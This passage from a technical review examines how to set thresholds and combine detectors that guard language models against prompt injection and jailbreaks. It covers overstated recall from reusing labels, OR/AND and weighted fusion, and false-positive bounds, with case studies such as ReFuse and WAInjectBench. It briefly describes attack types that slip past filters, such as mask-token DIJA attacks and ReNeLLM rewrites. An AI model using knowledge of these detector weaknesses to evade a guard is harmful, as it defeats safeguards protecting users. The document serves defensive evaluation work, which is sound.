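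An earlier resampling study used data from 13,255 participants who had completed a questionnaire for postnatal depression. It found an overstatement of 7 points in samples of 100 participants and 1 point in samples of 1,000, so the problem doesn't seem to be specific to the PHQ-9. Both studies chose cut-offs by J alone, and other objectives could give somewhat different figures.

These figures can be applied to a detector by matching the number of attacks, so the 200 attacks in the running example correspond to about 2,000 PHQ-9 participants. The overstatement shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so choosing a threshold on one fixed score should overstate recall by a little over 1 point. This estimate is rough because a detector's scores may overlap more or less than the PHQ-9's do, and it excludes any overstatement from searching over weights.

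### A small difference on chest X-rays

In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) tested a chest X-ray model on 1,047 radiographs from an Indian hospital network. For each of five conditions, they used those same radiographs to choose the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity. A threshold chosen using the labels of the data on which the result is reported is called an oracle threshold.

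To check how much this mattered, they split the radiographs into three parts, chose the threshold on two and tested it on the third, rotating so that each part was tested once. They did this for four conditions. The numbers of cases caught below are calculated from the sensitivities they report.

| Condition | Cases | Caught, threshold chosen on all the data | Caught, 3-fold check | Change in specificity |
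|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 54 | 45 | 45 | +0.003 |
| Fracture | 37 | 23 | 23 | −0.006 |
| Mediastinal shift (displaced organs in the chest) | 30 | 25 | 25 | −0.005 |
| Pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen) | 27 | 24 | 23 | +0.008 |

For the first three conditions, the number of cases caught is the same, so the differences of 0.002 or 0.003 in reported sensitivity come only from rounding. The largest difference Ranjit and colleagues report is 0.038, in the sensitivity for pneumoperitoneum, which amounts to one patient out of 27. They conclude that choosing thresholds on the evaluation set had "negligible practical impact".

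The check is too small to show that. If one patient in 27 changes outcome, an exact 95% interval for the share that would change in a larger group is about 0.1% to 19%. The result is also not far from the PHQ-9 figures. From those, with 27 to 54 cases per condition, we would expect an overstatement of 2 to 4 points, or about five patients over the four conditions. The actual loss was one patient, but chance could easily explain the difference. The search may also have been coarse, since all the chosen thresholds are multiples of 0.05, and a coarse search has less room to fit the sample.

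Ranjit and colleagues left the fifth condition, badly placed tubes and lines, out of the check. They say its 38 positive cases, among 869 radiographs that show a device, were too few to give stable thresholds when split into three parts. But three of the four conditions they did check had fewer than 38 positive cases.

Whether 0.038 is negligible depends on how few errors the operator can accept. For pneumoperitoneum, it raises the number of missed cases from three to four. If a safety filter has a reported recall of 0.990 and a true recall of 0.952, it lets through 48 attacks in 1,000 instead of 10. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts then has a 39% chance of getting at least one past the filter, where the reported figure implies 10%. (A gap this large is less likely at such a high recall, because recall varies less from sample to sample near 1.)

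Small errors in specificity can matter even more when the false-positive limit is low. The fracture detector has a false-positive rate of about 36%, so another 0.6 percentage points makes little difference. The same increase would raise a filter's rate from its limit of 0.1% to 0.7%, seven times what the operator allowed.

### Unstable thresholds with a stable F1

A classifier's chosen threshold can also vary widely between training runs with little change in its overall score. In *StutterStigma-TR*, Dölek and Sadeghzadeh (2026) trained a classifier, StutterStigma-BERT, to detect Turkish social media posts that stigmatise stuttering. They trained it 20 times with different random seeds, each time setting aside a different set of 482 posts for validation. For each run they tried 181 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, kept the one with the highest validation macro-F1, and applied it unchanged to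 the same 1,204 test posts.

The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.050 to 0.780. Here are the average test results beside those for a fixed threshold of 0.5:

| Threshold | Macro-F1 | Recall | Missed stigmatising posts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 85.17% | 78.17% | 108.70 | 61.80 |
| Chosen on validation data | 85.17% | 79.43% | 102.45 | 68.85 |

The search did not improve macro-F1, its target measure, but it changed the operating point, with about six fewer missed posts and seven more false alarms. The test set has about 706 non-stigmatising posts, so the false-positive rate rose from 8.8% to 9.8%. Macro-F1 doesn't show this trade, which could be good or bad for a moderator.

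The thresholds probably vary so widely because the classifier gives most posts a score near 0 or 1. Few posts would then score between 0.05 and 0.78, so many thresholds in that range would do about equally well. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh find signs that the classifier grows more confident as training continues, but they don't report how the scores are distributed. Each seed changed both the trained model and the validation posts, so the variation in thresholds doesn't come from the validation sample alone.

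This comparison evaluates both thresholds on test data, so it doesn't measure the gap between validation and test results. Other results in the paper give a rough idea of that gap. In a version of the task with three classes and no threshold, the final design had an average macro-F1 of 76.32% on validation data and 74.19% on test data, over the same three seeds. The validation posts were used in choosing this design from six candidates and in deciding when to stop training. But the score of the simplest candidate, an unmodified Turkish language model, fell slightly more, from 75.01% to 72.48%, so choosing among designs can't explain most of the drop. The choice of stopping point may have contributed, and the test posts may be harder.

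### Overtuning in searches over whole models

Much more data exists on hyperparameter searches, in which developers try many configurations of a model, such as different learning rates or network sizes, and keep the one with the best validation result. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of such searches. Each collection records validation and test results for every configuration, so they could check whether a search had replaced a better configuration with a worse one, a mistake they call overtuning.

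They measured overtuning relative to what the search could have gained:

relative overtuning = (final test error − lowest test error of any favourite) / (first test error − lowest test error of any favourite)

Suppose the first configuration has a test error of 0.200 and the best favourite during the search has a test error of 0.150. A search that ends at 0.155 has a relative overtuning of 0.1, because it has lost a tenth of the possible gain. A search that ends at 0.205 has a relative overtuning of 1.1, and the developer would have done better to keep the first configuration. Schneider and colleagues call overtuning severe when this figure exceeds 1.

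About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1, and about 10% had severe overtuning. The collections of runs differed widely. FCNet had almost no overtuning, while TabRepo and reshuffling had some in more than half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15%.

These percentages leave out about 38.5% of the runs, in which the search improved the test result by less than 0.001, because dividing by such a small improvement would give unstable or undefined values. The severe cases therefore make up about 6% of all runs, plus an unknown number among those left out. Some of the excluded runs may have been harmful, since a search that never improves on its first configuration can still replace it with a worse one. The relative measure can also make small losses look serious. If the best possible gain is 0.001, ending 0.002 above the lowest error counts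 as severe.

The main analysis also excluded runs with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, and kept only random and grid searches. These searches trained a new model for each configuration. A search over weights and thresholds on stored scores changes much less, so a developer can't treat the 10% as the chance that such a search will lower true performance. The figures do show that a search often doesn't lower true performance, and that an average over many datasets can hide the ones where it does.

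### When test labels enter the decision rule

The errors so far came from using labels to choose one setting for a whole dataset. In *On the Use of Unrealistic Predictions in Hundreds of Papers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that researchers can also use labels when deciding the output for each input. They examined research on graph representations, which turn each node of a network, such as a user of a social network, into a list of numbers. To test a representation, researchers train classifiers to predict each node's labels from these numbers, and a node can have several labels.

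The classifiers score every possible label, and a decision rule then determines how many labels to assign. In hundreds of papers, the rule took the true number of labels from the test data. If a test node had three labels, the rule assigned the three with the highest scores. This amounts to a separate oracle threshold for every node. In some of the papers, the researchers said they did this to avoid the effect of choosing a threshold.

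Lin and colleagues measured the effect on BlogCatalog, a common test dataset, with one widely used representation. In the table below, micro-F1 is the F1 of the pooled decisions for all labels, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label.

| Decision rule | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| True number of labels known | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Assign every label with a probability of at least 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
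| The same, but assign the top label if none reaches 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Scores are inflated by 0.08 on both measures compared with the plain 0.5 rule, but by only 0.02 and 0.03 compared with the rule that always assigns at least one label. The plain rule is a weak baseline because most labels are rare, so it leaves many nodes with no label. The second rule is a fairer comparison if every node is known to have at least one label. Even compared with that rule, knowing each node's true number of labels raises macro-F1 by an eighth.

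Lin and colleagues also proved that the true number removes a limit on micro-F1. Let Ki be node i's true number of labels and Pi the number that the rule assigns. Then

micro-F1 ≤ 2 × Σ min(Ki, Pi) / Σ (Ki + Pi)

If one node has one label and another has three, a rule that assigns two labels to each can score at most 2 × (1 + 2)/(4 + 4) = 0.75, even if the classifier ranks every correct label above every wrong one. Given the true number of labels for each node, the same classifier would score 1, the maximum. A higher maximum doesn't guarantee a higher score for an imperfect classifier, but scores on BlogCatalog were also higher with the true numbers.

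If every node has exactly one label, the number of labels is known in advance and the rule is legitimate. The practice therefore overstates results less on datasets where most nodes have a single label, which may be one reason it spread.

### What predicts a large gap

The number of positive examples matters more than the total number of inputs. Adding 10,000 harmless prompts to a split with 20 attacks makes the estimate of the false-positive rate more precise but leaves the estimate of recall as noisy as before. In research on automated model selection, Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Fabris and Freitas, who found that gaps between validation and test results were common on datasets of 1,000 examples or fewer.

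The number of settings tried is a less reliable guide to the size of the gap. Fabris and Freitas found no significant link between its size and the length of the search. Roelofs and colleagues, also cited by Schneider and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting in machine learning competitions where entrants repeatedly tested against the same public data. However, in a 2025 study, Schröder and colleagues found that longer searches using Bayesian optimisation widened the gap.

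Tuning detector weights along with the threshold should increase the overstatement, but none of the studies above isolated that effect. The PHQ-9, X-ray and stuttering studies all chose thresholds on a single fixed score. A search that also covers weights can fit the sample at least as closely. With the same number of positives and similar scores, the PHQ-9 figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for such a search. The best evidence on flexibility is still Cawley and Talbot's comparison of simple and flexible classifiers, which involved retraining.

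An unstable metric also adds to the gap. A developer can check a metric's stability by changing the decision on a single attack and recomputing the metric. In a PHQ-9 sample of 100 people, changing the decision on one case moves J by about 10 points. In the stuttering study's validation splits, where about 200 of the 482 posts are stigmatising, changing the decision on one of those posts moves macro-F1 by only about 0.2 points.

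Reusing evaluation labels overstates performance by an amount that depends on how many decisions use those labels. The overstatement from choosing a single threshold shrinks as the dataset grows. If the labels are used in the decision on every input, as in the graph papers, more test data doesn't help, because each new input's own label is used to decide it.

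## When do tuned weights beat equal weights or a simple rule?

Tuning the weights adds more ways to overfit, so it is only worth doing if the result beats combinations that need no tuning, such as an equal-weight average or the rule "flag the input if any detector flags it". In published detector comparisons, adding a second detector usually helps far more than tuning how the two combine.

### Putting scores on a common scale

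Equal weights don't give detectors equal influence if their scores are on different scales. If detector A returns probabilities from 0 to 1 and detector B returns logits from about −8 to 8, their average depends almost entirely on B.

Default cut-offs don't make different detectors' scores comparable, because a score near the cut-off can be stronger evidence of an attack from one detector than from another. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested several injection detectors on a mixture of benchmarks. At its default cut-off of 0.5, a detector called Jev missed 64.9% of attacks. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's detector, each missed more than 90% at their default cut-offs.

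There are three common ways to rescale scores:

- Standardising subtracts the average score of harmless inputs and divides by their standard deviation.
- Percentiles replace each score with the share of harmless inputs that score lower, so 0.99 implies the same false-positive rate for every detector. But all scores above the highest harmless one become 1.
- Calibration fits a curve that turns each detector's scores into probabilities of an attack.

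Whichever method the developer uses, its parameters are part of the setting, and the developer has to freeze them along with the weights. Multiplying a score by 10 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 10, so a tuned weight can make up for a difference in units, but equal weights can't.

*GuardNet* shows how an equal-weight average can give one network more influence than the others. It averages three networks and flags an input at 0.65, but one network gives only a yes-or-no vote. If that vote counts as 1 or 0, the other two scores must average at least 0.975 to flag the input after a "no", but only 0.475 after a "yes".

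Tuned weights can mislead in the same way. *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (Onitiju and Vakilinia, 2026) combines eight hand-built features. Its score for role impersonation, where a prompt tells the model to play a character without safety rules, is 0.70 times the prompt's similarity to known examples plus 0.30 times a feature for unethical requests. The paper describes the features as normalised, but its formula for the second one is a plain count of matching phrases. Similarity can't exceed 1, so it contributes at most 0.70. Three matching phrases contribute 0.90, which passes the threshold of 0.65 with no similarity at all, so the feature with the smaller weight can have the larger influence.

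### OR, AND and weighted sums

These are the main ways to combine detectors:

| Rule | Flags an input when | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| OR | any detector flags it | a threshold for each detector |
| AND | every detector flags it | a threshold for each detector |
| Majority vote | more than half of the detectors flag it | a threshold for each detector |
| Equal weights | the average of the rescaled scores reaches t | one threshold |
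| Grid-searched weights | the weighted sum reaches t | weights and threshold together |
| Logistic regression | the fitted probability of an attack reaches t | weights fitted to labelled scores, then a threshold |
| Likelihood ratio | the scores are sufficiently more likely for an attack than for a harmless input | a model of the score distributions, then a threshold |

If two detectors each have a recall of 70% and an FPR of 1%, and their errors are independent, an OR rule misses an attack only when both detectors miss it. This happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so recall is 91%. A harmless input passes only if neither detector flags it, so the FPR is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. An AND rule has a recall of 0.7² = 49% and an FPR of 0.01² = 0.01%. A majority vote of three such detectors has a recall of 78.4% and an FPR of 0.03%.

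Real detectors often miss the same attacks. If the correlation between the two detectors' misses is r, both miss an attack with probability 0.09 + 0.21r:

| Correlation of misses | Both miss | Recall under OR | Recall under AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 91.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 85.8% | 54.3% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

If the detectors' misses overlap but their false alarms don't, the OR rule still has the full 1.99% false positive rate (FPR) but gains less recall. Lowering one detector's threshold until its own FPR reached 1.99% would also raise recall, to 78.7% if its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. Under that assumption, OR is no better than the single detector once the correlation between misses passes about 0.59.

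A fair comparison of rules therefore holds the FPR fixed. Under the same normal model with independent detectors, the thresholds below give every rule a combined FPR of 1%.

| Rule | FPR of each detector | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 70.0% |
| OR | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| AND | 10% | 88.7% |
| Equal-weight sum | one threshold on the sum | 95.6% |

OR and AND ignore how confident each detector was. Summing the scores can flag an attack that both detectors scored as slightly suspicious, and it can pass a harmless input that only one detector scored just above its threshold.

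### The best possible rule

If we know how likely each combination of scores is for attacks and for harmless inputs, we can divide the first probability (or density) by the second to get the likelihood ratio. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that flagging the inputs with the highest ratios gives the highest recall possible at a given FPR.

If the detectors' scores are independent among attacks and among harmless inputs, the log of their joint likelihood ratio is the equally weighted sum of each detector's log ratio. Independent detectors therefore need no tuned weights once each score is on the log-likelihood-ratio scale. Unequal weights correct for imperfect scaling or for correlation between detectors. For example, if two detectors are near-copies, equal weights count the same evidence twice.

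Nobody knows the true distributions, and estimating the joint distribution of several scores takes a lot of data. Logistic regression is an approximation that needs less data. It models the log odds of an attack as a constant plus a weighted sum of the scores. This model is exactly right if attack scores and harmless scores follow normal distributions with the same spreads and correlations.

### Untuned ensembles

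*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of injections against web agents, which are AI systems that browse and act on websites. It combined five text detectors and, separately, five image detectors, without tuning any weights.

| Inputs | Rule | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Best single detector (PromptArmor) | 27.7% | 0.11% |
| Text | OR | 30.8% | 1.70% |
| Text | Majority vote | 5.9% | 0% |
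| Images | Best single detector (GPT-4o with a prompt) | 38.1% | 0.21% |
| Images | OR | 49.8% | 13.8% |
| Images | Majority vote | 1.2% | 0% |

On text, the OR ensemble caught about 31 more of the 991 attacks than PromptArmor alone, but it also raised 43 more false alarms among 2,707 harmless texts. Liu and colleagues describe the FPRs of both OR ensembles as slightly higher, but for images the rate rose by a factor of more than 60. Two weak image detectors, with FPRs of 9.3% and 4.5%, caused most of that increase.

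The text detectors' false alarms did not overlap. The reported rates imply 3, 3, 0, 11 and 29 false alarms for the five detectors, which add up to exactly the OR rule's total of 46.

The detectors overlapped more on some types of data than on others. PromptArmor caught 55% of malicious emails and messages, and another detector, DataSentinel, caught 39%. All five detectors together caught 71%, close to the 72% expected if they were independent. On image captions with explicit instructions, PromptArmor caught 40%, and two other detectors caught 13% and 10%. Independence would predict 53% for OR, but it caught only 40% because PromptArmor also caught everything the weaker detectors did.

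Majority voting failed because two of the five text detectors caught no attacks, so the other three all had to flag an attack to reach the three votes needed. A developer could have avoided this by giving the two useless detectors a weight of zero, which even a coarse grid of weights would allow.

False positives also accumulate under OR when a guard checks a page piece by piece. On pages of comments and issue reports, the text ensemble had an FPR of 2.48% per segment. Pages averaged 6.7 segments, so Liu and colleagues estimate that the ensemble would wrongly flag 15.5% of harmless pages if errors were independent.

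Weighting detectors' votes may change nothing. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a majority vote of injection detectors with a vote weighted by each detector's overall reliability. On 255 attacks and 195 harmless inputs, both were 73.6% accurate and missed 25.1% of attacks. Weights change a yes-or-no vote only if a minority of detectors outweighs the majority, which can't happen when the weights are similar.

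Consulting a stronger detector helped much more. Zhang and colleagues also tested a system that weights all the small detectors equally and consults GPT-4o when their vote is uncertain, and it missed 7.8% of attacks. Their full system, SCOUT, weights each detector by its record on similar inputs and missed 6.3%. The difference is about four attacks, and they chose SCOUT's operating point on the same benchmark.

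### What tuning added in ReFuse

ReFuse provides the clearest way to separate the benefit of a second detector from the benefit of tuning. Hazimeh and colleagues built it for diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked response and fill it in over several steps. One linear classifier uses the model's internal states for the prompt, and another uses its states at the masked response positions before any of the response is written. ReFuse multiplies the prompt classifier's probability by λ and the response classifier's by 1 − λ, then flags the request if the sum reaches a threshold τ.

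Hazimeh and colleagues tried 99 values of λ, from 0.01 to 0.99, and paired each with every threshold produced by the validation scores. They kept the frontier of settings that no other setting beat on both missed attacks and false alarms. They then rescaled both error rates to run from 0 to 1 and chose the setting farthest from the straight line between the frontier's two ends.

The validation split was 10% of 2,048 examples, or about 205, roughly half of them harmful. The sweep tried up to about 20,000 settings on these examples, very few of which were hard. On a test split of the same size, the two classifiers for the model LLaDA-8B made 7 and 8 errors, and those for Dream-7B made 2 and 4. If the validation split was similar, a handful of inputs determined which setting scored best.

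The table shows the results on all three models. ASR here is the defended ASR, averaged over nine attack sets. XSTest contains harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

| Model and measure | Prompt classifier | Response classifier | OR | Tuned fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, ASR | 11.27% | 11.58% | 3.74% | 3.31% |
| LLaDA-8B, XSTest refusals | 12.22% | 20.00% | 20.00% | 15.56% |
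| LLaDA-1.5, ASR | 12.34% | 13.13% | 4.17% | 3.99% |
| LLaDA-1.5, XSTest refusals | 10.56% | 18.89% | 19.44% | 15.56% |
| Dream-7B, ASR | 20.33% | 32.38% | 15.57% | 13.23% |
| Dream-7B, XSTest refusals | 28.33% | 32.78% | 32.78% | 33.33% |

On LLaDA-8B, tuned fusion of the prompt and response classifiers lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 7.96 points compared with the prompt classifier alone. Combining the two classifiers with OR lowered it by 7.53 points, so tuned fusion added 0.43. Most of the response classifier's benefit came from one attack, DIJA, which mixes mask tokens into the prompt to exploit how diffusion models work. OR cut DIJA's success rate from 63.4% to 6.3%. Averaged over the other eight attack sets, ASR was 4.75% with the prompt classifier, 3.42% with OR and 2.65% with fusion.

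Hazimeh and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but each test set has about 180 prompts, so their percentages can be converted to counts. Of roughly 1,600 attacks on LLaDA-8B, 60 succeeded against OR and 53 against fusion. Fusion stopped eight more ReNeLLM attacks than OR but four fewer DIJA attacks. Given these totals, the two rules must have disagreed on at least 15 attacks, with fusion stopping 11 that OR missed and OR stopping 4 that fusion missed. Even in that case, which is the most favorable to fusion, chance alone would give a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Many of the attacks are also rewrites of the same original requests, which weakens the evidence further.

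The drop in XSTest refusals, from 36 to 28 out of 180 prompts, is more convincing. LLaDA-8B refuses 22 of the 180 with no detector. The p-value for the drop would be 0.008 if fusion removed 8 refusals and added none, but 0.08 if it removed 12 and added 4. Per-prompt results would show how many it removed and added.

On LLaDA-1.5, fusion stopped only about 3 more attacks than OR. It again reduced XSTest refusals, by 7, but refusals of ordinary science, maths and coding questions rose from 3 to 8 out of 540. On Dream-7B, fusion stopped 37 more attacks than OR, 25 of them DIJA attacks, and XSTest refusals rose by one. That is a real improvement in ASR, but ReNeLLM still succeeded 89% of the time with OR and 87% with fusion, because changing the weights can't help when both detectors miss an attack.

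It is also unclear whether the weights produced these gains. The OR rule used the two classifiers' own verdicts, while fusion used both a tuned weight and a tuned threshold. Hazimeh and colleagues don't compare fusion with an equal-weight average with its own tuned threshold, so the threshold could explain the whole difference.

This is more likely because most of the response classifier's scores are close to 0 or 1, with a median of 0.9984 for harmful requests that the model answers. If both classifiers' scores were exactly 0 or 1, the weighted sum could only be 0, λ, 1 − λ or 1. A threshold no higher than the smaller weight would then act as OR, one above the larger weight would act as AND, and a threshold in between would follow the more heavily weighted classifier alone. Most of the 99 weights would therefore lead to the same decisions. Fusing logits instead would preserve the difference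 between 0.99 and 0.9999.

They also swapped detectors between two closely related models, LLaDA-8B and LLaDA-1.5. ASR rose from 3.31% to 4.31% on LLaDA-8B and fell from 4.00% to 2.62% on LLaDA-1.5. The effect of tuning is small by comparison, since both changes are larger than the difference between OR and tuned fusion on the same model.

A difference in operating point can also look like an improvement in the detectors. When Hazimeh and colleagues replaced the linear classifiers with small neural networks, ASR fell from 3.31% to 1.63%, but XSTest refusals rose to 22.2%. When they then chose a new threshold on XSTest itself to match the linear version's refusal rate, ASR was 2.84%. More than two thirds of the apparent improvement therefore came from refusing more prompts. The same check would have been informative for OR and fusion.

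### A search over eight features

Onitiju and Vakilinia searched a much larger space. They tuned eight weights for each attack category on 2,000 prompts, in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1. That allows 11⁸, or about 214 million, weight combinations per category, but the weights they report always add up to 1 within a category. There are 19,448 combinations that meet that condition, compared with 99 in ReFuse. If they also varied the thresholds in steps of 0.05, as the chosen values suggest, each category had about 389,000 possible settings.

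The search ended with very simple rules. For three of the five categories in their table of weights, the feature designed for that category has all the weight. The rule for obfuscation attacks, for instance, uses only the obfuscation score, which is the share of three hiding techniques that the prompt uses. A single technique gives a score of 0.33, so the chosen threshold of 0.30 flags any prompt that uses at least one of them, as would any other threshold above 0 and up to 0.33. The rules for privilege escalation and social engineering also reduce to flagging any match, so a person could have written all three rules without a search.

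The full system detected 83% of attacks on average, with an FPR of 5% on 400 harmless prompts. Onitiju and Vakilinia compare it with other defences but not with equal weights. They describe the 2,000 tuning prompts as 20% of the training data. The training data would then include all 10,000 adversarial prompts in the study, leaving none for a separate test.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

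Economists have compared tuned and equal weights for more than 50 years. They combine numerical forecasts, such as predictions of next year's growth, in the hope that the errors cancel out. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues review this work in *Forecast combinations* (2022) and find that a simple average often beats more sophisticated weighting, although the sophisticated weights should win in theory. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data. James Stock and Mark Watson named this gap between theory and practice the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they found that the best weighting schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data.

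The usual explanation is estimation error. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have standard deviations σ1 and σ2 and correlation ρ, the best weight on the first is

w1 = (σ2² − ρσ1σ2) / (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)

If the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 0.92 and 0.08. These give an error variance of 1.00, compared with 1.09 for equal weights. A forecaster who estimates the correlation as 0.95 would get weights of 1.88 and −0.88, and the true error variance would be 1.47. With 20 past forecasts, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so a mistake this large is possible. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports that estimated weights are often farther from the true best weights than equal weights are.

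Equal weights are optimal when all forecasts have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves a similar result for forecasts that are probability distributions, and argues that equal performance is a plausible default assumption when it is unclear which forecast is better.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes that noisy weights are the cause. It argues that, in large samples, estimating the weights adds almost nothing to the variability of measured performance, and that most of this variability comes from estimating the underlying forecasting models. On this view, the variability can hide even large differences between weights, so standard tests often can't distinguish tuned weights from equal ones. Whichever explanation is right, a small measured advantage for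 tuned weights is poor evidence that they are better.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared fitted regression weights with equal weights on standardised predictors. When predicting how faculty would rate graduate students, equal weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual ratings, and regression weights had 0.38 on new cases. But in a dataset of 861 psychiatric patients, regression was better at telling psychosis from neurosis, with 0.46 compared with 0.34. To use equal weights, a developer only needs to know which predictors matter and in which direction each one points. The direction is nearly always known for detector scores, because a higher score is supposed to mean an attack.

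The forecasting results don't carry over fully to detectors. Economists may have only a few dozen past observations, and their forecasts may use much of the same information, while a developer may have thousands of labelled prompts. But Wang and colleagues note that sudden changes in the economy hurt complicated weights more than simple averages. New kinds of attack could hurt tuned detector weights in the same way.

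### Choosing from a large library of models

Searching a grid of weights becomes impractical with dozens or thousands of models. In *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2004) instead built the combination one model at a time, each time adding the model that most improved the validation result of the averaged predictions. With a large library, a simple version of this search easily overfits the validation split.

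They used three remedies. They let the search pick the same model repeatedly, so a model picked 5 times in 20 steps gets a weight of 0.25 and the search never runs out of good models. They started the search from an average of several of the best models, which reduces the chance of a lucky early choice. Finally, they repeated the search on random subsets of the library and averaged the resulting combinations, so no single lucky model could dominate. With two or three detectors, there are few subsets to average over, but allowing repeats and stopping early still gives a coarse search over weights.

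### When detectors differ greatly in quality

Tuned weights have a clear advantage when one detector is much better than another. Take two independent detectors with normally distributed, standardised scores. Each detector's separation is the distance between its average attack score and its average harmless score, in standard deviations. These are the recalls at an FPR of 1%:

| Separation of A and B | A alone | Equal weights | Best weights |
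|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 2.0 | 37.2% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| 2.5 and 1.5 | 56.9% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| 3.0 and 1.0 | 75.0% | 69.2% | 79.8% |
| 3.5 and 0.5 | 88.0% | 69.2% | 88.7% |

When the detectors differ moderately, equal weights lose only 3 points. When they differ greatly, equal weights do worse than the better detector alone, and tuning is clearly worthwhile. But with separations of 3.5 and 0.5, dropping the weaker detector is nearly as good as finding the best weights.

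How much data this takes depends on how the developer finds the weights. In this model, the best weights are proportional to the separations, so a developer can estimate them from average scores. If the spreads are known, estimating the weights from 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs lowers recall by less than 0.1 points on average, compared with the best weights. With ten detectors, 20 attacks and 100 harmless inputs, it lowers recall by about 3 points, enough to cancel the gain in the second row.

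A grid search that counts missed attacks uses the data less efficiently, because only inputs near the threshold can change the count. In the second row, equal weights and the best weights disagree on about 7% of attacks. With 200 attacks, their measured difference in recall has a standard error of about 1.9 points, while the true difference is 3 points. Noise in setting the 1% threshold adds to this error.

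### Ways to limit the damage

Shrinkage moves the tuned weights partway back to equal weights. If the search returns 0.75 and 0.25, shrinking them halfway gives 0.625 and 0.375. For the detectors with separations of 3.0 and 1.0, the halfway weights have a recall of 77.7%, which keeps 8.4 of the 10.6 percentage points that the best weights gain over equal ones. Wang and colleagues describe a two-step version by Francis Diebold and Minchul Shin that sets some weights to zero, then shrinks the rest toward equality. They also cite studies in which non-negative regression weights were at least as accurate and robust as the simple average.

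Using a coarser grid of weights reduces overfitting only a little, since neighbouring weights make nearly the same decisions. Limiting the range of weights reduces it more. A grid of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 excludes extreme weights that might score best because of a few validation examples, although the developer should still test each detector alone.

Logistic regression uses every labelled score to fit the weights, by minimising the average log loss, also called cross-entropy. An attack with a fitted probability of 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11, one at 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, and one at 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Counting missed attacks at a threshold of 0.5 would not distinguish the first two. The developer then chooses the threshold separately, on the fitted scores. Because log loss measures accuracy over the whole range of scores, the weights that minimise it may not be the best ones at a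 very low FPR.

The equal-weight baseline takes almost no extra work to add, since ReFuse's sweep already included λ = 0.50. For a fair comparison, the baseline needs rescaled scores and its own threshold, chosen on the same validation split for the same FPR. The developer can then run both versions on the same test inputs and count the inputs where they disagree. If the tuned version is right on 11 of those and wrong on 4, equal weights remain a reasonable choice.

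## How can a threshold keep false alarms below a stated limit?

Developers commonly take the lowest threshold whose validation FPR stays within the limit, and *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* does much the same. This leaves no margin for sampling error, because the validation FPR comes from only one sample of harmless inputs. A developer needs a stricter threshold to claim, with 95% confidence, that the true FPR is at most 1% across all the harmless inputs the guard will meet.

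Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each, about half of them negative. For each dataset they chose the lowest threshold with a measured FPR of at most 5%. The true FPR was below 5% in only about half of the datasets, and cross-validation did no better.

### From ranks to true rates

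Suppose a developer has fixed the detectors and the weights, and then scores n new harmless inputs. The developer puts the threshold just above the (r + 1)-th highest score, so the guard flags exactly r of them. The true FPR then has a known distribution:

1. For each harmless input, let u be the share of all harmless inputs in the population that score higher. A threshold at that input's score has a true FPR of u.
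2. If scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, a randomly drawn harmless input is equally likely to fall anywhere in the population's ranking. Its u is therefore uniform between 0 and 1.
3. The n inputs give n independent uniform draws, and the highest-scoring input has the smallest u.
4. The (r + 1)-th smallest of n uniform draws follows a Beta(r + 1, n − r) distribution, with a mean of (r + 1)/(n + 1).

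This holds however good or bad the detector is. The true FPR exceeds a limit α when at most r of the n draws fall below α, so the chance of breaking the limit is a binomial sum:

P(true FPR > α) = Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n − j), for j from 0 to r

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three published injection detectors at the 0.99 quantile of their scores on 399 harmless prompts. Four prompts stay above each threshold, so the FPR on those prompts is 1.0% by construction. The true FPR follows a Beta(5, 395) distribution, which puts it between 0.41% and 2.55% with 95% probability. There is a 63% chance that it exceeds 1%. (This range covers only sampling error, and the FPR moved much further on some other datasets.)

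Keeping the false alarm rate below 1% with 95% confidence would require a threshold above all 399 scores. The chance of breaking the limit would be 0.99^399, or 1.8%. Allowing one false alarm among the 399 raises that chance to 9.1%, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

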